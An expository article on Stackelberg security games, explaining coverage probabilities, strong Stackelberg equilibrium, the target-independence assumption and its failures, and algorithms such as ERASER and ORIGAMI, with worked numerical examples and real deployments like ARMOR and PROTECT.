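# Target independence in Stackelberg security games

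## How a Stackelberg security game works

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a defender who has too few guards to protect every site and an attacker who chooses one to strike. The defender first sets the probability that each site will be guarded, and the attacker learns these probabilities before choosing. Game theorists and computer scientists use the model to work out which probabilities are best for the defender. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s studied markets in which one firm commits to a decision before its rival moves.

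Security agencies quickly adopted the model. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using the program ARMOR to randomise road checkpoints and the routes of dog patrols through the terminals. By January 2009, officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at the checkpoints it scheduled, according to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010). The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights, began limited use of a related program, IRIS, in October 2009. The US Coast Guard has used a third program, PROTECT, to plan boat patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011, according to *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012). Other ports, including New York and Los Angeles, followed. More recently, *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo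 and colleagues, 2026) proposed using the same kind of model to allocate scarce auditing and evaluation effort in AI safety, but the proposal has no results so far.

### Players, strategies and the order of moves

The *targets* are the things worth attacking, such as terminals, flights or port installations. The defender protects them with *resources*, such as patrols, dog teams or air marshals. A target with a resource on it is *covered*, and in the basic model a second resource on the same target adds no protection.

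A *pure strategy* is one definite course of action. The attacker chooses a single target, while the defender chooses a complete assignment of resources, in effect one day's roster. The number of possible rosters grows quickly with the size of the game. The dog patrols at Los Angeles allowed roughly 800. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a count of about 17 trillion for 100 targets and 10 interchangeable resources. Most later work takes its notation from this paper.

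A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The defender assigns a probability to each roster and draws one every day. A target's *coverage probability* is the sum of the probabilities of the rosters that include it. Suppose the defender has two rosters, one covering targets 1 and 2 and the other covering targets 2 and 3, and uses each half the time. Target 2 then has coverage probability 1, and targets 1 and 3 have 0.5 each.

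The defender cannot always assign resources freely. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so a marshal covers either no flights or at least two. A *schedule* is a set of targets that one resource covers together. In the simplest games, every schedule contains one target.

The defender commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker observes its probabilities before choosing a target. After weeks of watching an airport, the attacker may know that a checkpoint stands on a certain road one day in three, without knowing whether it will be there tomorrow. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) stresses the importance of this limit on what the attacker sees. If the attacker could also see the roster drawn for that day, randomising would gain the defender nothing over committing to the best single roster.

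The model describes one attack. A defender may use the same mixed strategy for months, drawing a new roster each day, but a single attack ends the game. An and Tambe describe infrastructure games this way in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*. They treat poaching and petty theft, where offenders return repeatedly, as separate kinds of game.

### Four payoffs for each target

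Each target has four payoffs, one to each player if the attacker strikes while the target is covered and one to each if it is uncovered. Kiekintveld and colleagues give this example for one target.

| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

An attacker who encounters a guard at this target loses 10, and one who finds it unguarded gains 30. The payoffs vary between targets, but covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered, an assumption known as target independence.

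Since the attacker knows only the probabilities, both players reckon in expected payoffs. Write *c* for the coverage probability of the target. Then, for either player,

expected payoff = *c* × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff if uncovered).

At *c* = 0.5, the attacker in the example expects 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 30 = 10, and the defender expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5. Both expected payoffs are linear in *c*, so each extra percentage point of coverage lowers the attacker's by 0.4 and raises the defender's by 0.25. At 75% coverage, the attacker expects 0 from an attack, and the defender still expects to lose 1.25.

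A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains, the other loses. The game in this table is not zero-sum. The designers of the airport and air marshal systems also avoided that assumption, partly because an attacker might count the publicity from a failed attack as a success. The Coast Guard's system started out zero-sum for simplicity, since a game with separate payoffs for each side needs more information from experts. In Boston, a firm of risk analysts supplied the payoff figures after considering economic damage, injury and loss of life.

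### An example with three targets and one guard

The example from here on is a small zero-sum game, in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The three targets are worth 10, 6 and 4 to the attacker if uncovered and 0 if covered. The defender has one guard, who can cover any one target.

Suppose the guard spends a third of the days at each target. An attack on any target then succeeds two times in three, so the attacker expects to gain 6.67 from the first target, 4 from the second and 2.67 from the third. The attacker chooses the first, and the defender expects to lose 6.67. The table compares this plan with three others.

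| Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Attacker's expected gain at 1, 2, 3 | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.67, 4, 2.67 | target 1 | 6.67 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 4 | target 2 | 6 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5, 4.2, 3.2 | target 1 | 5 |
| 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 5, 5, 2.67 | target 1 or 2 | 5 |

Equal odds do worse than no randomness. A guard who always stays at the first target limits the loss to 6, even though the attacker knows where the guard will be. Randomising helps only if the odds reflect the targets' values, as in the third row, where coverage is proportional to value. That rule is still a guess, and Jain and colleagues object to such weighting because it ignores how the attacker reacts to the plan. In this game, the defender can do better than any of the four rows.

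### Best response, the attack set and equilibrium

A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the other player is doing. Against equal coverage, the attacker's best response is to attack target 1. The *attack set* contains every target that gives the attacker the highest expected payoff. It contains only target 1 in the first and third rows of the table, only target 2 in the second, and both targets in the fourth.

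The standard solution of the game is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. It consists of a coverage plan and a target that together meet three conditions, here in the form that Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, use:

1. The target is in the attack set, so the attacker cannot do better elsewhere under this plan.
2. If the attack set holds several targets, this one is the best of them for the defender.
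3. No other feasible plan would give the defender more, once the attacker has responded to that other plan by the same two rules.

The third condition matters most because it means the defender cannot judge a change of plan by assuming the attack will stay the same. In the example, moving the guard to the first target full-time works well against an attack on that target, but under that plan the attacker goes to the second.

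Under this definition, a human attacker never miscalculates, which is a strong assumption. The Coast Guard's system, PROTECT, instead uses a "quantal response" model, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but sometimes chooses worse ones. Most of the theory about dependence between targets still assumes a perfect attacker.

### Why ties go to the defender

It seems odd to assume that an attacker with two equally good targets would pick the one the defender prefers. The assumption is harmless in a zero-sum game, because targets that tie for the attacker also tie for the defender. In other games it can matter a great deal, and ties are common. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that a defender who wastes no coverage will usually end up with a tie, since coverage beyond what makes a target unattractive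 would be better used elsewhere.

The justification is easiest to follow in a game without guards. In Conitzer's example, a leader chooses between Up and Down, and a follower chooses between Left and Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. A leader who can commit to Down gets 2, because the follower then prefers Right. The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture. With Up at 49% and Down at 51%, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. At 49.9% and 50.1%, the leader expects 2.499. This payoff approaches 2.5 as the mixture approaches an even split, but at exactly 50–50 the follower is indifferent.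 If the follower then played Left, the leader would have no best strategy, because the leader could always do slightly better by moving closer to an even split without reaching it. Assuming the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour makes 2.5 attainable, so a best strategy exists.

The rule that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour has little to do with goodwill, because the defender can usually bring about the favourable choice with a tiny change in coverage. This argument goes back to von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. In the fourth row of the table above, a defender who wanted the attack to fall on target 2 could move a little coverage from target 2 to target 3, which would make target 2 the attacker's only best response. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium also always exists, whereas a *weak* equilibrium, in which the attacker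 breaks ties against the defender, may not.

The adjustment can fail when resources have to follow schedules. Guo and colleagues construct a game with four targets, one resource and four possible schedules. Its strong equilibrium gives the defender −1/3 if the attacker, who is indifferent, chooses the second target. But no small change of plan makes the second target strictly the most attractive, because every shift of probability between schedules makes some other target more attractive than the second. Near the equilibrium, the defender can secure only about −2/3. A different plan, which splits the time evenly between the first and fourth schedules, secures very nearly −1/2. The strong equilibrium therefore overstates what the defender will get in this game and gives the wrong plan. This problem does not arise when a guard can stand at any single target, as in the three-target example.

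### What each side has to know

The attacker needs to know the coverage probabilities and its own payoffs. The defender must know the attacker's payoffs as well as its own to predict the attacker's response. In practice, it has only estimates of the attacker's payoffs.

Attackers may not actually observe the probabilities, since undercover officers are hard to count and surveillance is costly. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) asked what happens when a defender prepares for an attacker who observes the probabilities but faces one who does not. The natural solution for an attacker who cannot observe them is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. They proved that if a resource able to cover a set of targets can also cover any smaller part of that set, every strong Stackelberg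 strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender then doesn't need to know which kind of attacker it faces. The proof covers attackers who strike one target, and the result can fail when an attacker strikes several at once. In zero-sum games, such as the three-target example, the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide anyway.

### The computational vocabulary

Finding an equilibrium means solving an optimisation problem, and some kinds are far harder than others. A *linear program* involves choosing values for a set of variables to maximise or minimise a weighted sum, subject to linear constraints. Known algorithms solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A *mixed-integer program* also requires some variables to be whole numbers. Kiekintveld and colleagues, for example, use such variables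 to mark each target as attacked (1) or not attacked (0). A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in the large class called NP. According to Conitzer, computer scientists generally give up on finding an efficient method for a problem that is NP-hard.

Linear programming can solve any two-player Stackelberg game efficiently relative to the size of its payoff table, but that table can be very large. With 100 targets and 10 guards, a table with a row for every possible roster would have about 17 trillion rows.

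## What target independence says and what it leaves open

In most security games, the defender does not need a table with a row for every roster, because many rosters give the players the same payoffs for a given attack. If the attacker strikes the first terminal of an airport, for example, the payoffs are the same whether a second dog team was at the fifth terminal or the sixth.

In Kiekintveld and colleagues' model, payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered, which they call a crucial feature of the model. In *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012) let the defender choose a *security configuration* for each target from a finite list, and payoffs depend only on the attacked target and its configuration. For example, a company protecting its computers chooses among many antivirus and firewall settings,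 and the stronger ones have higher licence costs and cause more lost work. In their 2018 survey of the field, Sinha and colleagues describe the covered-or-uncovered version as a key assumption of many but not all security games. They name one exception, a model in which guards also protect neighbouring targets.

### The condition on payoffs

An *allocation* lists the configuration of every target. Write *s*(*t*) for the configuration that allocation *s* gives to target *t*, and *u*(*t*, *s*) for a player's payoff if the attacker strikes *t* under that allocation. Target independence holds if, for both players, every target *t* and any two allocations *s* and *s′*,

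if *s*(*t*) = *s′*(*t*), then *u*(*t*, *s*) = *u*(*t*, *s′*).

Under target independence, each player's payoff is the same for any two allocations that agree at the attacked target. With three targets, each either covered or uncovered, there are eight allocations and 24 combinations of attacked target and allocation. Without the condition, each player could have a different payoff for each combination, so describing the game could take 48 numbers. With it, 12 are enough, because each player has only two payoffs per target, one if it is covered and one if it is not.

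Target independence is a condition on single allocations, such as one day's roster, but it carries over to mixed strategies. An attack on a given target has only two possible payoffs for each player, so the expected payoff depends only on the probability that the target is covered. Two mixed strategies that cover a target with the same probability are therefore equally good against an attack on it, even if they cover other targets differently.

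Target independence applies only to the payoffs from the attack itself. Letchford and Vorobeychik's model separately subtracts the defender's cost for the configuration at every target, attacked or not.

Target independence can also hold when an attack does damage far from the attacked target. An attack on a fuel depot might ground every flight at an airport. If that would happen no matter how well the terminals were guarded, the loss from the grounded flights is a fixed part of the depot's payoffs, and target independence still holds.

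### A test for target independence

The assumption can be tested by holding an attacked target's protection fixed, changing the protection of another target, and checking whether either player's payoff from the attack changes. A single case in which a payoff changes violates the assumption, so confirming it requires ruling this out for every attacked target and every change in protection elsewhere.

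The game with three targets worth 10, 6 and 4 and a single guard satisfies target independence. For example, an attacker who strikes the second target while it is uncovered gains 6 whether the guard is at the first target or the third.

Suppose that a successful attack on the second target spreads to the third unless the guard is there. Attacking the second target then gains 10 when the guard is at the first target and 6 when the guard is at the third, so the game fails the test. Under the plan that covers the three targets with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, the attacker was indifferent between the first two targets, each worth 5 in expectation. With the spread, attacking the second target brings 1/2 × 10 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 6 = 7, and the attacker strictly prefers it. A defender who looked only at the second target's coverage would miss this change.

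Target independence has to be tested for both players, because it can hold for the attacker's payoffs and fail for the defender's. For example, an attacker who wants publicity might gain the same from blowing up a substation whether or not the factories nearby have generators, while the defender's loss depends heavily on whether they do.

### Why the best coverage still depends on every target

The defender must plan coverage for all targets together, even when their payoffs are independent. Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards, each able to protect any one target. The table shows the attacker's payoffs and the defender's best coverage. The last column shows the best coverage if the attacker's payoff from attacking target 4 when it is uncovered were 5 instead of 10.

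| Target | Attacker's payoff if covered | Attacker's payoff if uncovered | Best coverage | Best coverage after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | −4 | 2 | 33% | 36% |
| 3 | −4 | 4 | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | −5 | 10 | 67% | 52% |

Only target 4 has changed, but the best coverage is different at all four targets, partly because they share a budget. Their coverage probabilities can add up to at most the number of guards, which is two here, so guard time no longer needed at target 4 can be used at the others.

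The attacker's freedom to choose also links the targets. In the original game, the best plan leaves the attacker expecting exactly 0 from every target. More generally, to keep the attacker's expected payoff at a target down to some level *x*, the defender must cover it with a probability of at least

(payoff if uncovered − *x*) / (payoff if uncovered − payoff if covered),

where both payoffs are the attacker's. For target 4 and *x* = 0, this is 10/15, or 67%. The formula uses only the target's own payoffs and *x*, but the right value of *x* depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. There is little point in holding one target down to 0 if another offers 3.

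### Additivity when there are several attacks

If the attacker can strike several targets at once, the model needs a rule for combining the payoffs from each. Korzhyk and colleagues add them up, an assumption known as *additivity*. Additivity can fail even when payoffs don't depend on whether unattacked targets are protected.

Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, give an example of non-additive losses in a network of 20 nodes. The network's value is the number of nodes in each connected part, squared and summed, so the intact network is worth 400. Removing either node 1 or node 2 alone leaves 19 connected nodes, worth 361, for a loss of 39. Removing both splits the network into two halves of nine nodes, worth 81 each, for a loss of 238 rather than the 78 that additivity would give. But the loss still depends only on which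 nodes the attacker strikes and which of those are covered, so guarding a third node that the attacker doesn't strike has no effect on it.

Even with additivity, the number of attacks can change which target the defender should guard. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' games, the defender has one guard for two targets. The attacker gains more from attacking the first target, even when it is covered, than from attacking the second when it is uncovered. The defender loses 1 if the first target is attacked while uncovered, and 2 if the second is. An attacker with one attack always chooses the first target, so the defender should guard it. If the attacker has two attacks, it hits both targets, and the defender should guard the second instead.

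### What a guard protects and where it can go

*Security Games with Protection Externalities* (Gan, An and Vorobeychik, 2015) drops the usual assumption that a resource protects only the target where it is placed, because a security camera may watch several rooms and a patrol can respond to trouble nearby. In its model, a target is covered if at least one resource is at that target or at a neighbour that can protect it. This is the exception in Sinha and colleagues' survey.

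When a guard at one target also protects another, whether target independence holds depends on what the allocation describes. Suppose a guard at target A also protects target B, and the defender moves this guard to a distant target C. No guard stands at B before or after the move, but an attack on B would have failed before and now succeeds. Target independence therefore fails if the allocation is a list of guard positions, but holds if it is a list of covered targets, because the move changed B's own coverage. Gan and colleagues write their payoffs in terms of coverage, so the payoffs remain independent. The shared protection instead changes which combinations of targets the defender can cover.

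Schedules also restrict these combinations, but for a different reason. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, one air marshal can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. The marshal can't cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each while leaving flight 2 uncovered, so free assignment fails. Target independence still holds because an attack on flight 1 has the same result whether or not there is a marshal on flight 2. Gan and colleagues distinguish this case from their own because a marshal protects only one flight at a time.

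Sinha and colleagues add schedules to their four-target game. One guard can protect targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the other can protect 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. When both are on duty, they always cover exactly three targets. The payoffs stay the same, but the defender can no longer set each target's coverage freely within a total of two.

### More than one defender

Most security games have a single defender who controls every resource. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, point out that separate operators, each with its own interests, protect different parts of a power grid. In their simplest model, each defender owns one target, all targets have the same value, and the attacker strikes the target with the lowest coverage. A successful attack on one defender's target does not harm the other defenders.

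These payoffs satisfy target independence, but the defenders still affect each other, because a defender who adds protection makes the other targets relatively more attractive to the attacker. Target independence can also fail when there is only one defender. For example, one company may own two warehouses where a fire in either can spread to the other unless sprinklers stop it.

### Correlated coverage

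Target independence also differs from statistical independence. With one guard and three targets, guarding the first target leaves the other two uncovered, so the daily coverage of the targets is correlated. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, proved that some correlation is unavoidable when the defender always uses every resource. In that case, if a target is covered on only some days, seeing whether it is covered today always gives some information about the rest.

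In the standard model, correlation in which targets are covered together does not hurt the defender. Suppose two guards protect four targets, and each target is covered half the time. The defender could toss a coin to decide whether to cover targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, or could choose among all six possible pairs with equal probability. An attacker who knows only how often each target is covered expects the same payoff under both plans.

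The plans differ if the attacker can see part of the day's roster. Under the coin toss, an attacker who spots a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are uncovered. Under the six-pair plan, each of the other three targets still has a one-in-three chance of being covered. Xu and colleagues give a wildlife protection example in which two rangers patrol four areas using one of three rosters. A poacher who checks a single area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unprotected in the afternoon. Their remedy is to use the most random mixture of rosters that gives the same coverage probabilities. The payoffs in such a game are still independent, but the assumption that the attacker sees only the probabilities fails.

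Without target independence, correlation matters even if the attacker sees none of the day's roster. Suppose an attack on target 1 spreads to target 2 when both are uncovered. Both are uncovered on half of all days under the coin toss but on only one day in six with the six pairs, although each target's coverage probability is 50% in both plans. The defender therefore needs to consider the *joint distribution*, meaning the probability of each combination of covered targets.

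### Different uses of the word "independence"

Some authors use "independence" to mean additivity. Wang, Liu and Shroff (2016), in *Non-additive Security Games*, take the independence of targets to imply that the payoff of a group of targets is the sum of their separate payoffs. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, also describe additivity as an independence property. Additivity places no restriction on the payoffs in a game with a single attack, because there is nothing to add up, but target independence still does.

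Other definitions combine the two ideas. *Computing Randomized Security Strategies in Networked Domains* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2011) calls targets completely independent if decisions about one have no effect on the values of the others and payoffs are additive over all targets. The 2012 version of that work leaves additivity out of the definition. Vorobeychik's *Security and Network Effects* describes the assumption as independence of security decisions across assets. That wording is easy to misread, since a shared budget links the decisions even when the payoffs are independent.

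Lou and colleagues use "independent" more narrowly in their simplest model, where targets are independent if a successful attack on one defender does not harm the others. The same paper has an "interdependent" model in which damage spreads from target to target, but each player's payoff depends only on the attacked target and its configuration, so the model satisfies target independence as defined above.

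From here on, *target independence* means only the condition on payoffs, and *additivity* means that the payoffs from several attacked targets add up. Connected targets may or may not satisfy target independence.

### Terminals, hospitals, servers and bridges

Two terminals at an airport are usually independent targets. A bomb in Terminal 1 does the same damage whether or not there is a dog team in Terminal 2. The bomb might close the whole airport, but that loss is also the same in both cases. The terminals may not be independent if they adjoin. Vorobeychik notes that a fire or explosion in one building can affect its neighbours. If the defender can choose to install fire doors in Terminal 2, the damage from an attack on Terminal 1 depends on that choice.

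Whether a power station and the hospital it supplies satisfy target independence depends on how the hospital is protected. Suppose the defender loses 6 if the station is destroyed and another 10 if the hospital loses power. If protecting the hospital means posting guards at its doors, destroying the station causes a loss of 16 with or without them, so target independence holds. If it means installing a backup generator, the loss falls to 6 and target independence fails. The dependence is one-way, because extra guards at the station don't reduce the damage from a bomb at the hospital.

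Whether two servers on one network satisfy target independence depends on what their security settings do. An attacker who breaks into server A may be able to reach server B from inside the network. If B's firewall filters only traffic from outside, it doesn't affect this second step, and target independence holds. It fails if the defender can instead fix the flaw that lets the attacker move from A to B, because the expected damage from an attack on A then depends on B's configuration. Letchford and Vorobeychik's model of cascading failures relies on the first situation, which they argue is common because network defences often concentrate on external threats.

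Two bridges that serve as each other's backup pass the test if the attacker can destroy only one. Traffic moves to the surviving bridge, and a guard there makes no difference because nobody attacks it. The exception is when guarding a bridge means setting up a checkpoint that slows traffic, since losing the other bridge then does more harm. If the attacker can strike both bridges, additivity fails, because losing either one may cause only delays while losing both cuts the city in two. The guard at the second bridge then matters, but only because that bridge is also under attack.

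## Why independence makes the best defence computable

With 100 targets and 10 guards, there are 17 trillion possible rosters. Target independence lets the defender choose 100 coverage probabilities instead of a probability for each roster, and work out the rosters afterwards.

### From rosters to coverage probabilities

Suppose the attacker strikes target *t* and the defender draws roster *s* with probability *p*(*s*). A player's expected payoff is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*t*, *s*) over all rosters. Under target independence, *u*(*t*, *s*) takes one value for every roster that covers *t* and another for every roster that does not. The rosters that cover *t* have total probability *c*(*t*), the target's coverage probability, so the sum reduces to the earlier formula for the expected payoff, which is linear in *c*(*t*). *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) derives the same formula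 for an attacker who also randomises, weighting each target's expected payoff by the probability that it is attacked.

The defender therefore needs to consider only a mixed strategy's coverage probabilities, and can use linear programming to choose them. The table shows the saving for 100 targets and 10 identical guards.

| | Listing every roster | Using coverage probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that describe the defender's strategy | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 100 |
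| Payoffs for both players | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 400 |

Adding an eleventh guard would multiply the left-hand column by about eight and leave the right-hand column unchanged.

### What goes wrong when an attack spreads

Suppose two guards protect four targets. If an attack on target 3 succeeds, the defender loses 4. If target 1 is uncovered, the attack then spreads there with probability 0.5, and the defender loses another 10. Each of the three plans below covers every target half the time.

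| Rosters, drawn with equal probability | Chance that target 1 is covered when target 3 is not | Expected loss from an attack on target 3 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} or {2, 4} | 0 | 4.5 |
| {1, 2} or {3, 4} | 1 | 2 |
| All six pairs | 2/3 | 2.83 |

Under the first plan, target 3 is uncovered only on days when target 1 is uncovered too. The attack then costs 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and this happens half the time. Under the second plan, target 1 always has a guard when target 3 does not, so a successful attack costs only 4. In general, the expected loss is

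4 × P(target 3 uncovered) + 5 × P(targets 1 and 3 both uncovered).

The coverage probabilities fix the first term at 2, but the second can be anything from 0 to 2.5. Multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 for the second term, which is right only if coverage at the two targets is statistically independent, and it is not in any of these plans. A product of two unknowns is also not linear, so the planner could not use a linear program to find the best coverage.

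The defender in this game has to know how often one particular pair of targets is uncovered at the same time. If attacks could spread between any two of 100 targets, the defender would have to consider 4,950 pairs, and even more combinations if the spread depended on three targets at once.

### ERASER

In 2009, Kiekintveld and colleagues used the shorter description of the game in a mixed-integer program called ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources). Its unknowns are a coverage probability *c*(*t*) and a marker *a*(*t*) for each target, along with the defender's payoff *d* and the attacker's payoff *k*. The marker is 1 for the attacked target and 0 for the rest. Write *D*(*t*) and *A*(*t*) for the defender's and attacker's expected payoffs from an attack on *t*, both of which are linear in *c*(*t*). ERASER makes *d* as large as possible under four conditions:

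1. Exactly one marker is 1.
2. Each *c*(*t*) lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to at most the number of guards.
3. For every target, *d* − *D*(*t*) ≤ (1 − *a*(*t*)) × *Z*.
4. For every target, 0 ≤ *k* − *A*(*t*) ≤ (1 − *a*(*t*)) × *Z*.

*Z* is a number much larger than any payoff, used to switch constraints off. At the attacked target, 1 − *a*(*t*) is 0, so under the third condition *d* can be at most what the defender gets there. At every other target, the right-hand side is so large that the condition has no effect.

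The fourth condition makes the attacker choose a best response. Its left half requires *k* to be at least the attacker's payoff at every target, and its right half requires *k* to equal the payoff at the attacked target. In the game with targets worth 10, 6 and 4, the plan that covers them with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 gives the attacker expected payoffs of 5, 5 and 2.67. Marking the third target as attacked would require *k* to be 2.67 and also at least 5, so only the first two can be marked. When several targets tie, maximising *d* selects the one the defender prefers, as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

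With 100 targets, ERASER has 202 unknowns. The number of guards appears only as the limit on total coverage.

### One linear program per target

Because the markers must be whole numbers, this is a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time to solve in the worst case. Kiekintveld and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time method existed. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr showed in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (2010) that one exists when each guard covers a single target. They adapted a method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006 for ordinary payoff tables.

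The method removes the markers by trying every target. For each target *t\**, a linear program finds the coverage that maximises *D*(*t\**), subject to the limit on guards and to the condition that *A*(*t*) ≤ *A*(*t\**) for every target *t*. Its solution is the defender's best plan among those that make *t\** a best response. The defender then keeps the plan with the highest payoff across all targets. Some programs may have no solution, because no plan makes their target a best response. But every plan has at least one best response, so at least one program has a solution. The method therefore also proves that a strong Stackelberg equilibrium always exists, according to Columbia University's lecture note on Stackelberg games.

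A game from Korzhyk and colleagues shows why the defender has to compare the programs. One guard protects three targets. The attacker gains 1 from any uncovered target and 0 from any covered one. The defender gets 0 if the attack succeeds, and 1, 2 or 3 for stopping an attack on target 1, 2 or 3 respectively. The attacker strikes whichever target has the least coverage, so an attacked target can have a coverage probability of at most 1/3. The defender's best expected payoffs in the three programs are therefore 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The best plan covers all three targets equally, which leaves the attacker indifferent, and the attacker strikes the third.

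In this game it also matters that the attacker is self-interested rather than malicious. The plan that maximises the defender's guaranteed payoff covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. That payoff is only 6/11, or about 0.55.

The same approach works when each target has a list of configurations with different costs, as in Letchford and Vorobeychik's model.

### Turning coverage probabilities back into rosters

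A list of coverage probabilities is useful only if some mixture of rosters produces it. With identical guards who can each stand at any one target, such a mixture exists whenever no probability exceeds 1 and the total does not exceed the number of guards. Kiekintveld and colleagues give a geometric argument for this. When all *m* guards are in use, the permitted lists of probabilities form a solid with flat faces. At a corner of this solid, all the probabilities except perhaps one must be 0 or 1. Since the probabilities add up to the whole number *m*, the remaining one must also be 0 or 1. Each corner is therefore a roster with *m* covered targets, and every other point is a weighted average of corners, where the weights are the probabilities of using each roster.

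The mixture is easy to construct by hand. In Sinha and colleagues' game with four targets and two guards, the best coverage was 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The defender lays these values end to end as intervals on a line from 0 to 2, so that target 1 runs from 0 to 1/2, target 2 from 1/2 to 5/6, and so on. The defender then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and covers the target at that point and the target exactly 1 further along.

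| Random number | Targets covered | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1 and 3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1 and 4 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 to 5/6 | 2 and 4 | 1/3 |
| 5/6 to 1 | 3 and 4 | 1/6 |

No stretch is longer than 1, so the two guards are never at the same target. Adding up the rows gives the right coverage for all four targets. For example, target 4 has 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 2/3.

When guards differ in where they can stand, the linear programs need an unknown for each guard at each target. Suppose guard A can stand at any of three targets and guard B only at the second or third. A program might place A at the three targets with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B at the second and third with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Drawing the two positions separately would sometimes put both guards at the same target. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr avoid this with the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which splits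 any such table of probabilities into a mixture of assignments with no clashes. Here the mixture is:

- A at target 1 and B at target 2, with probability 0.4
- A at target 2 and B at target 3, with probability 0.3
- A at target 3 and B at target 2, with probability 0.2
- A at target 1 and B at target 3, with probability 0.1

An algorithm can find this mixture in polynomial time. Xu notes that a mixture of at most *n* + 1 rosters is enough for *n* targets, so a defender with 100 targets and 10 guards needs at most 101 of the 17 trillion possible rosters. Using so few is a drawback if the attacker can see part of the day's roster, and Xu and colleagues criticise most algorithms for security games for this reason.

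### ORIGAMI

Kiekintveld and colleagues also developed an algorithm, ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference), that computes the best coverage without general optimisation software. It works when guards are identical and can stand at any target, and when covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

It relies on two properties of these games. Extra coverage at a target outside the attack set changes neither player's payoff, so the defender should not spend any there. And adding a target to the attack set, without changing coverage at the targets already in it, cannot hurt the defender, because the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The defender should therefore make the attacker indifferent among as many targets as possible. ORIGAMI does this by gradually lowering the payoff *x* that the attacker can get:

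1. Sort the targets by the attacker's payoff when they are uncovered. Begin with only the highest in the attack set and no coverage anywhere.
2. Lower *x* to the uncovered payoff of the next target on the list. Compute the coverage needed to hold every target already in the attack set down to *x*.
3. If there are enough guards and no target needs full coverage, adopt this coverage, add the next target to the attack set and return to step 2.
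4. If there are too few guards, divide the remaining guard time among the targets in the attack set. Each target's share is proportional to 1 / (payoff if uncovered − payoff if covered), which lowers the attacker's payoff equally at all of them.
5. If a target would reach full coverage during step 2 or 4, the attacker's payoff cannot fall below what that target offers when covered. Set *x* to this floor, or to the highest floor if several targets have one, and compute the coverage that goes with it.

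If the list runs out before the guards do, the algorithm goes straight to step 4. This happens in the game with one guard and targets worth 10, 6 and 4.

| Stage | Attacker's payoff *x* | Coverage of target 1 | Coverage of target 2 | Coverage of target 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower *x* to the value of target 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lower *x* to the value of target 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.933 |
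| Divide the remaining guard time | 3.87 | 0.613 | 0.355 | 0.032 | 1 |

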